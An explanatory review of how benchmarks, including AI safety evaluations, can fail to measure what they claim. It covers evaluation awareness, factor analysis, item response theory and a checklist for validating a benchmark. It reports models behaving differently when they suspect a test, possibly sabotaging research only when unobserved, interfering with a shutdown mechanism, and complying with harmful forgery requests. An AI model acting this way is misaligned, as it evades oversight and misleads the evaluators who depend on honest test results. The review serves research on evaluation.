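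All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. More recent criticism concerns whether safety benchmarks define what they measure. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, cite a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues that covered nine safety benchmarks. Four did not define the phenomenon they tested, and eight had no human results for comparison.

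### When a test changes the behaviour it measures

Even a well-defined safety benchmark can mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise one evaluation awareness. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share u of cases when it does not suspect a test, and a share v when it does. If it suspects a test in a share s of test cases and a share t of real ones, then

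misbehaviour in tests − misbehaviour in use = (s − t)(v − u).

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it does not suspect a test (u) and 5% when it does (v). If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases (s) and 10% of real ones (t), it misbehaves in 8% of test cases but 18.5% of real ones. The difference disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings or if suspicion does not affect its behavior, so noticing a test is not enough to invalidate the result. The formula assumes that the test cases otherwise resemble real use.

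### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical purpose. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The models' AUC (0.5 for guessing) for telling the two kinds of transcript apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's models, the newest did best.

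Some of this success could come from the choice of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats rather than agents' work, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a model that went by format alone would have an AUC of about 0.60. The models did much better. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, and that every judge generally found Claude's transcripts more realistic. They consider their results an upper bound on what models notice without being asked, if the models answer honestly.

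The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to separate two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested, the task itself and an unrealistic simulation. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers took coding tasks that staff had given to Claude and repeated them in a simulated workplace. When models had to pick the simulation from a pair of transcripts, most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

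The models could still recognise the institute's actual safety tests, in which they worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Their reasoning often mentioned how sensitive the tasks were. Such suspicion matters less if the same tasks would also arouse it in real use, because s and t would then be equal. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

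Researchers can also count how often models mention testing unprompted. In the institute's scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some 2025 tests. They also report Anthropic's finding that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during Sonnet 4.5's training.

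These rates depend heavily on the scenario and the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a leading model that mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge its alignment.

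A model that does not mention a test may still have noticed it. Heidari and colleagues examined the internal activity of six open models and found a pattern in each that distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness that it was being tested, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers contained such a sign. The models may have recognised tests without saying so, but the pattern could also reflect differences in style between the questions and the conversations.

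### Changing a model's suspicion

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this with three open models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They collected passages of reasoning that did or did not mention a possible test, and found the direction in the models' internal activity that best separated the two groups. They then adjusted some of each model's weights along this direction to make reasoning about a possible test more or less common.

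The models received 150 harmful requests, such as one to forge a transcript from Stanford University. Each request also had a second version with an obviously invented name, such as "Test University". A model counted as complying if it used the document-writing tool it was offered.

| Share of harmful requests carried out | Invented name, unaltered model | Real name, unaltered model | Real name, less suspicion | Real name, more suspicion |
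|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 69.7% | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 20.8% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied with harmful requests more often when they were more suspicious of being tested, perhaps because a forged document seems harmless in a test. A safety test could therefore make these models look less safe than they are in use. Qwen3 complied twice as often when Abdelnabi and Salem suppressed its suspicion, so a test could make it look safer than it is.

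Changing the weights may also have weakened the models' refusals for reasons unrelated to suspicion. This is a particular concern for Qwen3, which complied at least slightly more often whether its suspicion was raised or lowered. Adjusting the weights by the same amount in an unrelated direction would help test this. Abdelnabi and Salem also saw no significant change on two sets of harmful requests that did not involve tools, though they suspect that the language model judging those answers missed some differences.

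*Value Leakage* (2026) used a simpler method. It measured how much models' own values bias their answers, then added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was designed to test the model's behaviour. This greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models shown. But the sentence also hints that the model should be careful, so the bias might fall less in a model that came to suspect a test on its own.

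Studies that only compare answers with and without a mention of testing are harder to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work that links such mentions to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that these mentions have little effect on behaviour.

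QwQ's suspicion of being tested was associated with refusal but did not seem to cause it. Before any changes to the model, 16.4% of the passages that mentioned a test came from requests it carried out, compared with 38.8% of the other passages. Yet making QwQ more suspicious led it to refuse fewer of the forgery requests. Abdelnabi and Salem think that the requests that did not arouse suspicion were less harmful. If so, the harmfulness of a request caused both the suspicion and the refusal.

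### Is this a kind of shortcut?

If a model refuses harmful requests only when it infers that it is probably being tested, it does well on the benchmark and badly in use. This fits the definition of a shortcut, although shortcuts usually come from training data in which the wrong rule gives the right answers. A model could instead infer that it is being tested from its general knowledge of how companies evaluate AI, and change its behaviour for reasons that no single feature of the training data explains.

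The usual remedy is also harder to apply. Experimenters can move a star to a different corner, but they can't remove the fact that a model is being tested, only the signs of it. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that starts with a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Most of the conversation is then authentic, but the earlier replies still come from another model. When they replaced up to nine messages in this way, differences due to the original model remained.

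Better models do not necessarily reduce this mismatch either. If newer models keep getting better at recognising tests, s will rise relative to t, and the same safety benchmark will become less informative unless suspicion stops affecting behaviour.

### From behaviour to motives

When a model misbehaves in a test, researchers often describe the result in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. Gupta and colleagues argue that these descriptions often go beyond the evidence. They distinguish evidence of how often a behaviour occurs, evidence that it causes harm in realistic use, and evidence of what causes it. A claim about motives needs the third kind, including experiments that rule out simpler explanations.

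In one experiment, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that much of this behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task.

Gupta and colleagues also tested two existing detectors meant to identify deception from a model's internal activity. The detectors often classified false statements as deceptive even when there was no intent to deceive, as in sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" or the translation of somebody else's lie. They lacked discriminant validity, because they responded to falsehood or to the setting as well as to deception.

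Another dispute concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it misbehave more widely. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Part of the effect may come from training on any unusual data, harmful or not.

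The blogger shash42 cites this paper as a review of problems similar to benchmark shortcuts. The comparison fits the deception detectors, which were wrong because they relied on surface cues. It fits the shutdown experiment less well, because the models did interfere with the mechanism and only the explanation was in doubt.

Gupta and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that calls for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Critics could also say that words like "deception" help policymakers understand a risk, and that strict standards would discourage the exploratory work that finds new problems.

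Gupta and colleagues reply that evidence of the behaviour alone can justify monitoring, further investigation and reporting requirements. They accept describing models in human terms if each study defines those terms, and they accept exploratory work if researchers label it as such. They object to presenting uncertain findings as settled, which could direct safety work to the wrong problems and damage the field's credibility.

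This reply answers much of the objection about precaution, since a model that blocks a shutdown is a problem for its operator whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions should help if the model misunderstood what it was supposed to do, but they would be much less reliable if it was trying to keep itself running. In that case, it might also resist in situations the test did not cover.

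## How to check what a benchmark measures

Gupta and colleagues ask safety researchers for stronger evidence, but weak evidence is common among all kinds of language model benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* to see how their makers defined, built and justified them.

### What the makers of 445 benchmarks documented

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then discarded papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

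| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | about 37% |
| Items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 84.0% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 46.6% |

These figures are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything published after 2024.

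Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to test and measure its parts separately, avoid unrelated demands such as a difficult answer format, and choose items that represent the whole ability. Benchmark makers should also explain the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models with statistical tests, analyse the models' errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. An exam reused as a benchmark may not represent the whole ability. For example, students take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

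Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores. But its makers also presented it as a way to study reasoning, and said that its problems require both reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues would measure how much each contributes, since a model that misreads a problem gets the same mark as one that reasons badly.

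Documentation alone does not prove whether a benchmark is valid. A team may choose good items without defining the ability they test or reporting a statistical test. SWE-bench uses real coding tasks, which the reviewers counted as evidence of validity, but its tests still accepted wrong patches and rejected correct ones.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

How much evidence a benchmark needs depends on what people want to conclude from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems to distinguish claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which one cannot. Accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct.

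| Claim based on a high olympiad score | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| The system will solve other olympiad problems | The tested problems cover the full range, and the test conditions match those in the claim |
| It will solve linear algebra questions from a textbook | Olympiad scores predict scores on the textbook questions |
| It has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert | The score agrees with other measures of mathematical reasoning, can be told apart from measures of other abilities, and reflects every part of the ability |

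All three claims require good coverage and matching conditions. The textbook claim does not require a theory of mathematical reasoning, because one score only has to predict the other. An olympiad test can therefore be useful for a narrower purpose even if it does not establish expert reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues also apply the framework to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts do much better on it than non-experts, which suggests that it tests specialised knowledge. However, the questions may not cover some subfields, and the results may not carry over to other question formats. A claim about general reasoning requires much more evidence than a claim about answering such questions.

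The framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and its makers call their own ratings subjective. They also want claims about constructs to rest on an account of how abilities relate to one another and to observable results, which AI research does not yet have. These gaps matter for regulation too, because the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and that risk is much harder to measure than accuracy on a set of questions.

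### Common factors

One way to study constructs is to look for patterns in the scores of many models. In the simplest form of factor analysis, model j's standardised score on benchmark i is

xᵢⱼ = λᵢgⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where g is a factor that affects every benchmark, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is everything else. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, imply a correlation of 0.72.

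A single common factor accounts for most of the variation in language models' test scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), it accounted for 66%, compared with 40–50% in typical human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% using principal component analysis, a related method, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

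Such percentages depend partly on how many benchmarks researchers include. If each of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r with every other, the first principal component explains a share

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

of the variation. When r is 0.5, this is 60% for five benchmarks but 51% for fifty, although the benchmarks are no more closely related in the first case.

Finding a strong common factor also does not show what that factor is. Vocabulary, shoe size and running speed all rise together among schoolchildren of different ages, so a factor analysis would find a strong common factor, but it would mostly reflect age. Among language models, the factor could be a general ability, but it could also reflect model size, the amount of training data, or skill at answering in the required format.

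There is evidence that the dominant factor partly reflects model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this factor correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities was better at predicting performance on new data. These results don't show that the factor reflects only size, since larger models may really be more capable. Researchers could test this by checking whether the factor still predicts performance among models of the same size.

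Desai found that a benchmark's format also affects which scores rise together. The effect was especially clear for benchmarks that used a language model to judge free-form answers, which tended to group together even when they covered different subjects.

Correlations can still show that a particular benchmark is mislabelled. For each suspect benchmark, Desai compared its average correlation with benchmarks on the same subject to its average correlation with benchmarks on a different subject, ignoring the signs of the correlations. BBQ accuracy had an average correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of social bias. For DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, the average was 0.14 higher with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias tests. Models taking this test judge whether a described person earns over $50,000, and differences between groups lower their scores.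 A model that knows more about existing inequality may therefore score worse.

This method can distinguish some safety tests from tests of capability. Scores on OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with scores on other tests of excessive refusal than with scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. A mismatch between a benchmark's label and its correlations is a reason to examine its questions, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is mislabelled, because the other benchmarks with the same label could be the faulty ones.

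### Item response theory

Factor analysis treats each benchmark as a single score, whereas item response theory uses the answers to individual questions. In its basic form, the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

P = 1 / [1 + e^(−(θⱼ − bᵢ))],

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, 12%. Recht and colleagues used a very similar formula to explain why ImageNet models kept their order on new photographs.

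Researchers choose the values for each model's ability and each question's difficulty that best fit a table of results. This puts models and questions on the same scale, so researchers can estimate a new question's difficulty by testing it on models whose abilities they already know. The fit can also reveal suspicious questions. For example, if weak models solve a question more often than strong ones, the official answer may be wrong.

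Desai used this method to test whether two benchmarks measure different abilities, by comparing predictions based on one shared ability with predictions based on a separate ability for each benchmark. For pairs of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, predicting from separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011 on average. The increase was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of not refusing harmless ones, where a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

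The basic formula assumes that a single ability explains the answers within each benchmark, so a sound test that deliberately combines several abilities may fit it badly. A good fit also does not show which ability the benchmark measures, since "skill at using word overlap" could fit the formula as well as "skill at inference" does.

### Too many easy questions, or none in between

The mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark affects which model scores higher. In an invented example, model A is better on easy questions and model B on hard ones.

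| Illustrative figures | Easy questions | Hard questions | Test with 90% easy questions | Test with 50% easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75.0% |

Neither test contains marking errors, but someone who mostly has hard questions to answer should choose model B, which ranks lower on the first test.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used item response theory to look for this problem in 25 benchmarks. They rescaled difficulty to run from 0 to 1 and compared each benchmark with a target distribution. If both have n items sorted from easiest to hardest, with difficulties z and u, the mismatch is

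(1/n) Σ |zᵢ − uᵢ|,

the average distance that the items would have to move to match the target. The mismatch was at least 0.10 for ten of the benchmarks. ScienceQA had the largest, 0.178, followed by MATH-500 with 0.164. Sun and colleagues also prove that a small mismatch limits how far a benchmark can misstate the difference between two models, provided that this difference does not change too abruptly with difficulty.

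This comparison measured benchmarks against an even spread of difficulty. Sun and colleagues defend that target as a neutral default when nobody has stated a preference, and accept that other targets may be better. Because the comparison didn't use the range that each benchmark's makers intended, it doesn't show that ten benchmarks missed their makers' aims. A large mismatch is a warning to check whether a benchmark's difficulty suits its intended use.

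They also looked for ranges of difficulty with no questions. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. The largest was 0.217, in a mathematics test with 40 problems, but the programming benchmark HumanEval had a gap of 0.165 despite having 164. If a model in training improves only on problems whose difficulty falls within such a gap, its score may hardly change, and its developers may abandon a promising method.

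Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions until their estimated difficulty fell within the gaps, and people checked the results. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21–39%. This improves the spread of difficulty, but the new questions may allow the same shortcuts as the old ones. Estimates of difficulty also don't show why a question is hard. For example, a programming task that rejects correct solutions will look very difficult.

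### Disabling part of a model

Correlations between models cannot show what any one model needs to pass a test. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) therefore damaged individual models and observed which scores fell. For each of ten abilities, they used a diagnostic dataset to estimate which parameters mattered most. They then set the top 1.024% of the parameters in certain layers to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks.

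If S is the original score, S′ the score after the damage and c the score expected from guessing, the ability's impact is

(S − S′) / (S − c).

For example, if a model's score on a four-option test falls from 70% to 61%, the impact is 9/45, or 20%.

In three models, most benchmarks depended on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels depended on different mixtures of them. Disabling an ability sometimes improved a score, which suggests that abilities irrelevant to a task can interfere with it.

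This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model and measured the effect. But the diagnostic datasets are tests too, so someone must check that they measure the abilities they are named after. The same parameters may also serve several purposes. If disabling "reasoning" parameters also damages the model's ability to process grammar, scores will fall on many tests that require little reasoning. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen parameters would show how much of the drop is due to general damage. The method also requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

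### Finding the step that failed

A low score may come from a part of the task that has little to do with the ability of interest. A multimodal model that puts events from several cameras in the wrong order, for example, may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged where a camera was. To study this problem, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) divides ten complex tasks into 46 steps. It tests 12 models on the steps in three conditions: without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps that a step depends on, and with wrong answers to them.

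Let N be accuracy without help and C accuracy with correct earlier answers. The share of errors that the help removes is

(C − N) / (1 − N).

| Kind of step | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with correct earlier answers | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

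The models did worst on the cognitive steps without help, but when given correct answers to the earlier steps, they did better on these than on spatial or temporal ones. Hu, Potetz and their co-workers attribute 54% of the cognitive failures to errors in earlier steps, so the low score without help doesn't by itself show that reasoning was the models' main weakness.

This figure may be too high. Wrong earlier answers also raised accuracy on cognitive steps in 10 of the 12 models, so listing the earlier questions may have helped by showing the models how to divide up the problem, whether or not the answers were right. The researchers also sometimes marked correct answers on the image itself but gave wrong answers only as text, so the two conditions differed in more than correctness. If a model still fails when given correct earlier answers, the step being tested may not be the cause, because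 the list of earlier steps may be incomplete.

The experiment is still useful for deciding what to fix. Supplying the single most helpful earlier answer gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. In one task, it raised accuracy on the final step from 27% to 65%. The step whose answer helped most was often not the least accurate one, so a developer who worked on the least accurate step could miss the main cause of failure.

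A model can also fail a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a language model whose score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% after further training, while nearly all its other scores improved. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because its training no longer taught it to produce the marker that ends a text. When the researchers corrected this, the score rose from 25.1 to 66.4 without any change to the training data.

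In a second case, the training data did matter. The model solved two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and none of those in AIME 2026, even with 128 attempts at each problem. The researchers identified the combinations of operations it had trouble with and trained it on examples that required them, without increasing the total amount of such data. It then solved eight problems in each year's set. The researchers learned that the low scores in the two cases had different causes only by examining the answers and changing one thing at a time.

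### Trying to beat a benchmark before release

Benchmark makers can look for faults before anyone relies on the scores. Shashwat Goel, who blogs as shash42, proposes that they try to raise scores on a new benchmark in the easiest way they can. He suggests they first imagine training a model on many similar questions until it scored 90%, and ask what that model still could not do. They can then train small models, improve the prompts and harness, and consult people who work on similar tasks. When Goel asked a coding agent to find shortcuts in a dataset, it found some, so his team redesigned the evaluation.

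Goel's example is PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve small language models. People interpret the score as a sign of progress towards AI that can improve itself. But he thinks the most promising strategy under these limits is to find written reasoning from a stronger model and train the small model to imitate it. At the time he wrote, the two best agents did this in most runs. A company that already has the strongest model could not improve it this way.

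Goel argues that a shortcut current models don't use will still matter once developers start competing for higher scores, because people and training algorithms both tend to find the easiest route. This is a good reason to remove shortcuts early, but he goes too far in concluding that a benchmark measures only the easiest way to raise its score. A model that nobody has trained for the test may do well because it has the intended ability.

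Goel also criticises making a benchmark harder by keeping only the questions that a leading model fails. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each question. After one attempt, the makers discard the questions it solved and publish the rest, on which its score is zero. If the same model tries again, it will score about 70%, which will look like rapid progress. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, but the makers could measure it by running the model several times before filtering.

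### A procedure for checking a benchmark

The checks work best when those that take the least effort come first and evidence from actual use comes last. In this invented example, a housing charity wants a model to read tenancy agreements and answer tenants' questions. It is considering a benchmark of 1,000 agreements, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tenant may keep a pet.

1. State the claim. "The model understands contracts" is too vague to test. The charity could instead claim that the model will correctly answer 95% of the questions that tenants bring to its offices. If housing lawyers agree that the benchmark covers these agreements and questions, its score is relevant to the claim, though not yet sufficient. If all the agreements follow one landlord association's template, the charity should limit the claim to that template or find more agreements.

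2. Name the cheapest rule that would score well. Most agreements that mention pets may forbid them, so a program could do well by answering "no" whenever it finds the word. If the charity finds such a rule, the benchmark does not require the ability, but the model may not be using the rule. If nobody finds one, the benchmark has survived only as much searching as people have done. A search by a trained model, as in the Test-set Stress-Test, is stronger evidence than a few guesses by the benchmark's makers.

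3. Remove the essential input. Here, that means asking the questions without the agreements. A score well above 50% shows that many answers are predictable from the questions alone, though not that the model ignores the agreements. A score near 50% makes a strong clue in the questions unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the rule about the word "pet", which depends on the agreement.

4. Separate the rules with a shifted test. The charity could collect agreements that mention pets in order to allow them, along with equally long and complicated ones that forbid them. If the model answers "no" to both kinds, it is probably following the suspected rule or a similar one, and the charity should not trust it with such clauses. If it does equally well on both, it does not depend on that rule, though it may depend on another. If it makes as many scattered errors on both, the language of the agreements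 may simply be too difficult.

5. Audit the items. Lawyers should check a random sample of the official answers, and also read the model's explanations for both its correct and its incorrect answers. If many of its supposed errors turn out to be right, the test is at fault and the charity should correct the marking before drawing conclusions. If the marking holds up, the errors are real, but they may still be due to a poor prompt. A clean sample only limits how common faults are. If the lawyers find none in 100 randomly chosen items, the true rate could still be about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 5%.

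6. Vary the harness. The charity should try different wordings, answer formats and ways of supplying long agreements. Desai found that formatting could matter a great deal. On four benchmarks that were sensitive to it, the rankings of models had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from an earlier evaluation, compared with 0.74 on ten others. If a new harness raises the score without supplying any of the solution, the original score understated what the model can do. If the score barely changes, the result is more trustworthy, but only for harnesses like those tested. The charity should also report the score from the harness it will actually use.

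7. Check whether the score predicts outcomes in use. For this, the charity needs results for several models on new cases from its offices, with lawyers judging the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If models with higher benchmark scores also give tenants more correct answers, the charity can use the benchmark to choose between similar models, even if it is unclear which ability the benchmark measures. To support the 95% claim, it must also check how often the chosen model is right, because a benchmark can rank models correctly and still overstate their accuracy. If the scores do not predict the outcomes, they are a poor basis for the choice, even if the benchmark passed every earlier check. The charity should first rule out that it tested too few cases, or that the models were too similar for a difference to appear. It should repeat this check when the models or the agreements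 change, and more urgently if developers have begun to train for the benchmark.
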